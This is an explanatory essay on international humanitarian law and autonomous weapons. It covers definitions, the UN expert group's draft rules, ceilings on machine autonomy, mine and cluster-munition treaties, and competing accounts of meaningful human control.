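# Limits on machine autonomy and requirements for human involvement in the law of autonomous weapons

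## Autonomous weapons and the law that already governs them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. United Nations documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Armed forces have used some of them for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to every weapon. Since 2014 governments have been discussing in Geneva whether existing law is enough. Much of their disagreement is about whether a new limit should apply to what the machine may do by itself or to what the people who use it must know, decide and be able to do.

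### What makes a weapon autonomous

Specialists use the term "critical functions" for identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon identifies a target when its sensors and software classify an object as, for example, a tank. It selects the target when it singles out that tank for attack, and engages it when it applies force. The legal debate mostly leaves aside the other functions that many weapons perform by themselves, such as flying a route.

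In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, explains how an autonomous weapon works. After someone switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, which is the set of readings it treats as a target, such as the infrared signature of a certain type of armoured vehicle. A match triggers the strike. None of this needs artificial intelligence. A landmine works the same way with a very crude profile, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It does not count missiles that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen, or software that recommends targets to an officer.

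States long lacked a common definition of autonomous weapons, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They now have a working definition from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), the forum in which they discuss these weapons. The December 2025 draft of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand or if soldiers can use it without killing anyone, so the word "lethal" barely narrows the definition.

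As the group settled the final wording on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do. He recalled, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that delegates had considered but not adopted versions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A gun with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to meet the definition even if its crew normally fires it by hand.

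How soldiers use a weapon also matters, not just what it can do. The US delegation, speaking on *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), asked whether people's concerns are about the type of weapon or how soldiers use it, and gave the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks. A gunner might fire the same missile at a column she has been watching for ten minutes, or send it over a ridge in the hope that it finds one. In den Bosch made a relevant distinction between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves and a whole class of targets from which the system picks. He said that a weapon that works through a class stays inside the definition.

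### Approving, supervising, launching

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) sets out five levels of autonomy, slightly adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the two lowest levels, a person chooses the target, either alone or from a program's suggestions. The three higher levels differ in the person's role.

A person may have to approve each attack after the program selects the target. Alternatively, the program may select and engage targets while an operator watches and can override it or abort the attack. Or a person may only set the weapon's mission and launch it, taking no further part. Military writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively.

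The easiest way to tell these apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. A weapon that needs approval for every attack will not fire, while one that is only supervised will. Someone who has only to launch the weapon has nothing left to do after that. A weapon that needs approval for every attack therefore falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, while a supervised one falls inside it, however attentive the operator.

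The Phalanx, a close-in gun on US warships that shoots at incoming missiles, is the standard example of a weapon that humans supervise. The Harpy NG is an example of one that humans only launch. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can circle within a pre-set box for several hours and dive on targets that fit its parameters. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that civilians may enter the box after the launch, in which case the conditions that justified the launch no longer hold.

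So far, militaries have mostly kept autonomous weapons within tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they do to civilians is well known. But the ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armed forces invest in swarms, AI for targeting and loitering munitions for offensive use.

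Autonomous weapons are attractive because they react faster than a person can and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. But the user must decide to use force earlier, when they can only assume what the situation will be at the time of the strike. The ICRC (2026) says in an advocacy paper that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Most of the legal difficulty comes from this lack of knowledge.

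### The rules on attacks

Three rules of IHL matter most for autonomous weapons. The first, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Attackers may destroy a bus while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it has gone back to taking children to school. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds have left them defenceless, are also protected.

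Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians. Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Destroying an apartment block full of families to kill one sentry on the roof would clearly breach this rule.

Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, if commuters crowd a bridge at noon but nobody crosses it at night, and a night attack would serve just as well, the planners should wait for night.

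All of this depends on circumstances that can change in seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what the signals mean. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. An officer watching the scene can at least weigh such things, unlike one who launched a weapon three hours ago.

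When the legal judgement must be made depends on what counts as one attack and when an attack starts, and lawyers disagree about both. Some would treat five strikes by an autonomous weapon as one attack, others as five; some hold that an attack starts at activation, others when something triggers the strike. In the ICRC's view, each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person is certain to be making an assessment. On this view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That may be manageable for a ship's gun covering a patch of open sea for an hour, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it honestly for a munition that roams over a town all day.

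IHL also bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, however carefully they are used. The ICRC thinks this ban already covers autonomous weapons whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain. It compares using them to blind firing, and worries most about machine-learning systems whose functioning can change after activation. Even a perfectly predictable weapon can be used in an indiscriminate attack. Someone who sets one to strike troop carriers breaks the law if they use it where civilian vehicles could well trigger it.

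### Whom the rules bind

The GGE's rolling text states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The person who launches a missile can commit a war crime, and so can a commander. States have their own duties, which for many include a legal review of each new weapon. The ICRC adds that it is misleading to describe a weapon as "deciding" to attack, because a human always makes the decision to launch it and is responsible for whether the attack is lawful.

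Boulanin and colleagues derive three conditions from existing law. The user must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably enough to know whether they would be lawful, operate the weapon within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to a responsible person. Beyond that, they found no general answer in IHL on how much human involvement it requires, and they describe two ways of reading it. On one reading, IHL is only about effects, so militaries may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, IHL also requires humans to evaluate and judge, so a lawful result is not sufficient.

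Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys four enemy tanks in an empty desert, and nobody on the launching side had considered what else it might hit. If the law is concerned only with the weapon's effects, it is not obvious that anything went wrong, but if it also requires human judgement, somebody has failed in a duty even though nothing else was hit. The ICRC firmly holds that the rules presuppose human judgement in each context. Russia draws a different conclusion from the same law. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties in September 2026, its delegate agreed that human control matters for compliance but said that states should choose the forms and methods of that control for themselves.

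### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class, though the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines is a partial exception. It bans devices that explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. If the ICRC is right to count mines as autonomous weapons, the states in that convention have already outlawed one crude type. General bans also apply to autonomous weapons, so one that released nerve gas would be illegal because of the gas.

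The talks about a broader instrument take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for restricting or banning weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers. The parties set up the GGE in 2016 after three years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all parties to the convention, and other states and organisations can attend as observers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice one determined government can hold up all the others. The GGE still adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument in September 2026. But that November, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the parties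 instead gave the group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They left the instrument's legal status undecided, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Two kinds of limit

A legal limit on these weapons can be an autonomy ceiling, which sets the most that a machine may do by itself. For example, a ceiling might forbid a machine to hunt people. A limit can also be a human-involvement requirement, which sets the least that people must know, decide or be able to do, such as a rule that a commander must understand what the machine will attack. The best-known name for a requirement of this kind is "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

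In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states both to prohibit any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people, and to keep the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control. An investigator checking whether an army had respected the prohibition would begin with what triggers the weapon and what the army used it against, but would need information about the commander to find out whether the commander understood the weapon.

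## Ceilings on what a machine may do alone

An autonomy ceiling is a legal rule that limits how much a machine may do by itself, and compliance depends on facts about the machine or its task. For example, if a rule bars weapons from searching for targets by themselves for more than an hour, a weapon that searches for seventy minutes breaks it, even if the officer who launched it knew the area well and foresaw everything the weapon would meet. A fifty-minute search would comply even if the officer knew nothing about what was there.

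Drafters must decide what a ceiling measures and where to set it. Some measures are yes-or-no, such as whether the weapon can attack people, and others are quantities, such as square kilometres or minutes. Drafters have suggested ceilings on the machine's functions, on its targets, on the area, duration and number of its attacks, on its freedom to change its own instructions, and on its unpredictability.

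### Functions

The simplest ceiling would forbid a machine to select and engage a target alone, so a person would have to choose every target or approve every attack. Under the UN working definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without a person, so this rule would ban all autonomous weapons, including both the Phalanx and the loitering munition.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, traces a ban this wide to a strict ethical view that a person must reason about every use of force. Even on that view, the study allows a possible exception for purely military targets with nobody inside, such as missiles and drones. The practical reason for an exception is that a ship facing many incoming missiles has to identify and hit them faster than any crew can approve the shots.

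A ceiling on the functions a machine may perform alone must also define "alone". If a program picks the targets and an operator presses the button each time without looking, the weapon still formally requires a human. Boulanin and colleagues regard such a weapon as in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. The July 2024 version of the UN rolling text, which the British campaign group Article 36 reproduced and annotated in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), dealt with the problem by counting weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous. That closes the loophole, but an investigator applying the rule now has to find out whether the operator really considered the target.

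### Targets

Under a narrower limit, the machine may select and engage only certain targets. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding two such limits to a UN draft.

One of them, numbered 35 bis, would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing or using an autonomous weapon that is "designed or used" so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" sets it off. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The ICRC's main legal reason is that a person's protection can change faster than a stored profile can reflect.

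The words about presence, proximity and contact also appear in mine law. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's protocol on landmines and booby-traps, defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same terms, but only includes mines "primarily designed" to go off that way. A state can therefore argue that a mine built for vehicles falls outside the definition, even if a person can also set it off. The ICRC's text omits "primarily". Its second part covers weapons that work quite differently from mines, such as a drone that compares its camera image with a stored picture of a soldier.

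The proposed ban depends on what the weapon's target profile represents, not on who dies in the strike. It would not protect tank crews, because the profile represents the tank. The wording leaves unclear whether the ban would cover motorcycles, since a profile for a moving motorcycle arguably represents the rider as much as the machine.

The other proposed addition, 36(b) bis, reads: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Under IHL, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature. A hill may become a target because of its location, a hotel because troops are using it to sleep in, and a bridge because of its purpose, if the enemy is about to cross it. In its position paper, the ICRC explains that it would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military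 by nature because the status of other objects can change, as when the troops leave the hotel, and because judging an object's purpose requires working out what the enemy intends, which a target profile cannot capture.

Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon tuned to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of submarine. But if an army sets its weapon to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, families fleeing in similar trucks may well trigger it.

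The ICRC claims only that this ceiling lowers the risk. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, but destroying it would bring no military advantage, and IHL does not count an object as a target without one. A working tank may be standing beside a clinic, where an attack could harm civilians. The proposed line is also weaker than the position paper, which recommended restricting the weapons' design as well as their use. The ICRC wanted the line in the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control because it thought a user who has limited the targets has more control over the result. The line is still a ceiling, since an attack on a hotel would violate it however much judgement went into the launch.

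### Area, duration and number of attacks

The user's information becomes less reliable as time passes after launch and the weapon covers more ground, because civilians may arrive or soldiers may surrender. For this reason, *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, finds fixed defensive guns less worrying than mobile weapons. The crew of a fixed gun is next to it, can see its surroundings, and knows roughly where its shots will go.

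The July 2024 UN draft would have required states to limit the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of an autonomous weapon's operation, along with the number of engagements. It gave no figures, and neither does the ICRC. Such a rule requires limits without specifying them, so an army could technically comply by allowing a weapon to operate for a week over a thousand square kilometres.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the numerical limits open. Boulanin and colleagues took experts through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that probably no single combination of limits suits every case. Two hours of operation over a suburb, for example, is likely to put more civilians at risk than two hours over empty ocean. Kayser and Pletsch report that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others have a few preset modes.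 They see an advantage in the first kind, because the user has to think about what the mission needs.

An army can enforce these limits by fixing the weapon in place, programming a boundary into it, switching it off by radio or fitting a self-destruct mechanism. A weapon that reliably self-destructs after six hours can still do harm before then, and Article 36 cautions against treating switches and self-destruct devices as a solution in themselves.

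An illustration with invented figures gives a feel for how much area and time matter. Suppose an army targets a type of troop carrier, and civilian vehicles that match the target profile appear at a rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of wrong matches is the rate multiplied by the area and the time:

- for a search of 100 square kilometres lasting two hours, 0.002 × 100 × 2 = 0.4;
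- for a search of 25 square kilometres lasting half an hour, 0.002 × 25 × 0.5 = 0.025.

With a quarter of the area and a quarter of the time, the expected number of wrong matches falls by a factor of sixteen. If the vehicles turn up independently, the chance of at least one wrong match drops from about 33% to about 2.5%. A ceiling on targets also lowers the expected number, by reducing the rate. If the army switched to a profile that a tenth as many civilian vehicles match, the expected number for the long search would be 0.04.

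However, an army that wants the whole 100 square kilometres searched for the whole two hours can use sixteen short searches, each within the tighter limit, and the expected total is 0.4 again. Shorter searches reduce the total only if somebody checks new information between launches and cancels some of them. Capping the number of attacks does not help much either if the cap applies to each weapon and the army can send any number of weapons.

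The calculation assumes that the rate is the same everywhere and at every hour, which is not true of any road. It counts vehicles that appear during the search but not those already there at launch. It also counts every match as a strike, which assumes that the weapon detects everything, never runs out of ammunition and has nobody supervising it. It leaves out passengers, bystanders near a correctly chosen target, and enemy efforts to deceive the sensors. In a real war, the commander would have to guess the rate.

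A figure of 0.025 does not make an attack lawful either, because proportionality also depends on the military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues stress that neither the advantage nor the civilian harm is easy to quantify, let alone the relation between them.

### Changing its own instructions

The 2024 draft would also have required states to ensure that a weapon could not change its mission parameters "without appropriate control and human judgement". Mission parameters presumably include the type of target, the area and the time limit. A munition sent to attack radars in one valley could not, on its own, switch to attacking trucks in the next valley if it found no radars.

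This ceiling does not restrict most machine learning. Engineers can train a recognition program on a million images, freeze it and load it into a weapon without coming near the limit. The concern is a weapon that keeps learning after activation and changes how it selects and attacks targets in response to what it encounters. Boulanin and colleagues cite a description of such weapons as "unpredictable by design". Such weapons are also hard to reconcile with legal reviews of new weapons. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review if learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, but no one can repeat it for a weapon already in the air.

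However, the draft's wording would let a weapon keep to all its parameters and still change what it attacks. A weapon instructed to attack tanks could gradually learn to classify large tractors as tanks, and so attack them without any change to its instruction. To prevent this, drafters would also have to require that the recognition software stay frozen from activation to the end of the mission. The drawback for the army is that the weapon could no longer adjust to a decoy it had not seen before.

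### Predictability

The ICRC wants a treaty to explicitly ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it thinks IHL already prohibits. The ban would apply whether the unpredictability comes from the weapon's design or from how people use it, and the user would have to be able to predict the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty.

Nobody can ask for complete certainty because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, engineers cannot foresee how a system will behave in every situation. Even the effects of a program made of simple if-then rules are hard to predict, because they depend on what is around the weapon when it fires. The ICRC's hardest cases are complex swarms, where the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any one drone. Predictions of a swarm's behaviour are probability distributions over expected conditions, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander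 could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis.

A ceiling on unpredictability therefore has to allow some of it. The 2024 draft required effects to be "adequately predictable", which leaves whoever applies the term to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable.

This form also fits the definition of a ceiling least well, because whether a weapon is predictable depends on who is predicting. The sergeant who launches it may not understand it as well as the engineer who built it. The rule becomes a true ceiling only if drafters tie it to a measurable property of the weapon, such as the share of realistic trials in which it attacks the wrong object. Mine law already does something similar for a simpler kind of failure.

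### Capability and use

Any of these limits can apply to what a weapon is able to do or to what people do with it. A ceiling on capability makes the weapon itself illegal. If a treaty forbids weapons that can attack people by themselves, a state breaks it by building one, even if it never uses the weapon. Under a ceiling on use, the same weapon may be lawful on open water but unlawful in a harbour town.

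Existing law limits both what a weapon is capable of and how it is used. The ban on indiscriminate weapons limits capability. The ICRC reads it as requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. The ban on indiscriminate attacks limits use and depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons covers both with the words "designed or used". A drone with a stored profile of a human figure would fall under "designed", while a gun built to shoot down missiles would fall under "used" if its crew reset it to fire at swimmers.

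Limits on capability are attractive because they take effect before a war, when nobody is under pressure to bend them. But they can also rule out harmless uses, and they are hard to apply to autonomy because a software update may add or remove the forbidden ability. The ICRC partly answers the first objection by noting that bans on anti-personnel mines and on lasers designed to blind people have not stopped armed forces from developing anti-vehicle mines and lasers for use against equipment.

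### Ceilings in existing treaties

For more than a century, states have set legal limits on weapons that go off by themselves. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The convention limits only the time a mine spends uncontrolled, so a crew could in principle keep a floating mine under control all day and still comply. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed their target. States whose mines did not yet meet these requirements undertook to convert them as soon as possible.

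The convention has done poorly as a legal instrument. It binds its parties only if every state fighting in the war is also a party, and according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. Drafters who limit one kind of trigger should therefore expect engineers to develop others. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

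*Amended Protocol II* sets more exact figures for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter by aircraft, artillery or rocket. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently disables it, for instance when a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the backup may fail in no more than 10 of them. These limits apply to the design of a whole stock, so a single live mine on day 121 does not prove a breach.

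Mines laid by hand must meet the same figures unless they are in a marked area, monitored by soldiers, with a fence or something similar to keep civilians out. Mines that throw their fragments in one direction can go without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if they are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians away. Both exceptions allow more latitude for mines with people close by. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and have no percentages to meet.

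These figures were the main answer to anti-personnel mines only until 1997, a year after the protocol, when most states banned such mines altogether. The ICRC presents this as a lesson that restrictions were not enough, and many governments clearly held that view. But the protocol let states delay the self-destruct requirements for existing mines for up to nine years, so when the ban came it was far too early to tell whether mines that met the figures would have been safe enough.

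In the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a ceiling decides which weapons escape a ban. The parties may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, which scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. The definition leaves out a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
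- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Specialists call these weapons sensor-fuzed, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. Their autonomy is part of what makes them lawful under the convention. The convention bans bomblets that explode where they land but may exempt those that find a vehicle by themselves, on the reasoning that a weapon that singles out its target does less damage to its surroundings. Legal commentators whom the ICRC cites take the word "object" to mean that the exception is for weapons used against vehicles and equipment, which would make it an early, if only implied, limit on the choice of targets.

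All five conditions concern how the munition is built, and an inspector could check most of them on a workbench. None limits how many of these munitions an army may fire at once, or where. Ten of them could release up to ninety submunitions over a town, each searching for its own target, and only the general rules on attacks would restrict this.

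## Requirements for human involvement

Whether an army has met a human-involvement requirement depends on what its people knew, decided or could do when they used force. Suppose a rule forbids an officer to launch an autonomous weapon unless she has checked the target area for civilians in the last ten minutes. Two officers launch identical weapons into the same empty valley. One has just checked it for civilians using drone footage, and the other has not checked it. Only the second officer breaks the rule, although both weapons do the same thing.

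A usable rule requiring human involvement must specify whom it binds, what they must do, by when, and what they must control. The phrase "meaningful human control" specifies none of this by itself. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase could mean control over whole weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

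### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was less strict. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the ministry could show that the system assessed the rules of war properly.

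Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) called on the government to clear up the contradiction. It mainly argued that requiring "human control" alone excludes almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. A person who typed in a search area and then left could count as being in control. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to rule that out. It wanted the operator and the attack's planners to have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. It also wanted to require a person to take a positive step to start the attack, and to hold the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack accountable for the outcome.

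Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but thought control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely consideration.

That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) added the example that nearly everyone has used since, of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Article 36 also considered sensor-fuzed munitions of the kind that the cluster munitions convention exempts. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch but does not control what the munition then hits. Going by heat alone, it could strike a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there,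 so it did not conclude that such weapons are beyond control.

By May 2014, the group Article 36 (2014) was asking states to write meaningful human control into law, and the phrase became a major theme of the UN talks that month. Some governments disliked it, and US policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. In Article 36 (2016), a background paper for the talks, the group's managing partner Richard Moyes explained that "meaningful" mainly indicates that a definition is still needed, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would need one too. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, still found that the concept needed a more precise definition.

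### Attempts to fill the gap

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes place requirements on many people. They ask designers for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and that does not fail catastrophically. They say users need accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and its surroundings. Someone must start the weapon while that information is still accurate, and there must be a way to intervene in time. The organisations that produced the weapon must be accountable, as well as the commander.

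These demands cover the periods before, during and after the fighting, but a commander must still make a legal judgement about every attack. Roff and Moyes set surprisingly loose requirements for timely intervention. They allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow the intervention to come from another system, so a program that shuts the weapon down when a sensor fails would apparently be enough.

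Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, and knows only what sensors and computers report. A bomber pilot may hit a target that other people chose. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles or aircraft while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre thought that people were in control in all these cases and looked for what the cases had in common. They arrived at three components:

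- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful;
- proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

On this account, nobody needs complete information. A pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, as long as the trust is not blind. Each person is responsible for their own part.

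Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against stricter requirements from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. In May 2014 ICRAC demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. This objection is fair for weapons with short flights but much weaker for a munition that loiters for hours, since a rock does not pick among targets and the scene hardly changes during its flight.

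They also distinguished two reasons for wanting a concept of meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to ensure that soldiers can obey existing law. Others see it as an additional rule, so that an attack could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal because no human had meaningful control over it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will, in particular John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia of open spaces may see every reason to run into the street and help an injured stranger but still be unable to go, because the process behind their behaviour is not responding to reasons.

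Applied to a weapon, this gives a "tracking" condition. The whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell out the part about facts with a pair of conditionals adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Take an officer who relies on a system to learn whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if both of these hold:

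- if children were there, the system would report them;
- if no children were there, the system would not report any.

Past accuracy is not enough to show that an autonomous weapon is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures showed it. The program would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon with the same flaw could do well in every trial and then fail in a village that looked different from the test sites.

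Their other condition, "tracing", is that people can trace what the system did to at least one human who helped design it or used it, and who has a proper moral understanding of it. Similarly, drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we hold them responsible because they chose to drink. An operator who was helpless at the critical moment may likewise be responsible for accepting the system without checking it. If the designers made checking impossible, they are responsible instead.

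Neither condition requires anyone to act at a particular moment. The relevant reasons may be those of a programmer or a legislator, so a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it. The conditions would be hard to apply as a legal test. An investigator would first have to decide whose reasons were relevant, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept is open to dispute, and then work out how the system would have behaved in situations that never arose.

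Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for a single formula is the mistake. They want people to do three jobs: catch the machine's errors, be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and make the decisions about life and death themselves. How closely people must be involved to do those jobs depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Their default is strict: a person chooses every target, alone or from a program's suggestions. States could then agree on exceptions:

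- a person may merely approve the program's choices if people already picked the targets during planning, or if the weapon operates somewhere without civilians, such as the high seas;
- a person may merely supervise, with a veto, if the weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles;
- launching the weapon and leaving it alone is unacceptable, unless the area and time are so tight that the choice of target is really the launcher's.

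Loitering, learning and swarming are all reasons for closer human involvement. The model has the advantage of settling what happens when states cannot agree, because the strict default then applies. But the default amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons with negotiated exceptions. States that already own loitering munitions would have to give them up first and then persuade all the other states to permit some of them again.

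### The conditions that recur

The same five conditions keep turning up in these accounts, under different names:

- the person understands the system, including what will trigger it and how it tends to fail;
- the person knows the situation, especially which civilians are within the weapon's reach;
- the person has time to decide while that knowledge is still current;
- someone can intervene, by withholding the attack or stopping it;
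- someone is answerable for the result.

Disagreement is sharpest about intervention. ICRAC treats the ability to abort as indispensable, while Horowitz and Scharre think a commander can do without it.

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) ("Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems"), a study by the German Bundestag's research service, contains a very similar list. The study was completed on 6 November 2026 for a member of the Bundestag and does not represent the parliament's own view. Its criteria are information about and understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of stepping in, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. The list has no separate criterion for time to decide. It has two for intervention, which is sensible because an operator may have a stop button that takes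 effect too late.

The research service concludes that the law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in, or to what extent (quoted in Wiegold 2026, *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*). In its view, how much intervention is necessary depends mainly on the state of the technology and the abilities of the particular weapon, so a better weapon would need less human involvement. Moyes, by contrast, says that his argument does not depend on what the technology can do, because the law addresses humans and requires them to make certain judgements.

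### The button and the light

A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up. On all the accounts, the presser lacks meaningful control, but for different reasons. For Horowitz and Scharre, the decision is uninformed. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, nothing about the target could change what the presser does. Their account leaves open whether other people, such as the designers, might control the system.

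The example also shows that the conditions cannot simply be added up. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for how well a state controls a cyber weapon, with illustrative weights of 0.25 for understanding it, 0.25 for predicting it, 0.30 for being able to override it, 0.10 for having time and 0.10 for being able to audit decisions afterwards. Suppose we mark each from 0 to 1 and apply the weights to the presser. He gets 0 for understanding and 0 for prediction. But he can refuse to press, the bulb may stay lit as long as he likes, and a log records every press, so he could get full marks for the rest:

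0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.50

That gives half the maximum to a person who does not know what they are shooting at. A legal rule would need a minimum for each condition, so that a good stop button could not make up for knowing nothing about the target.

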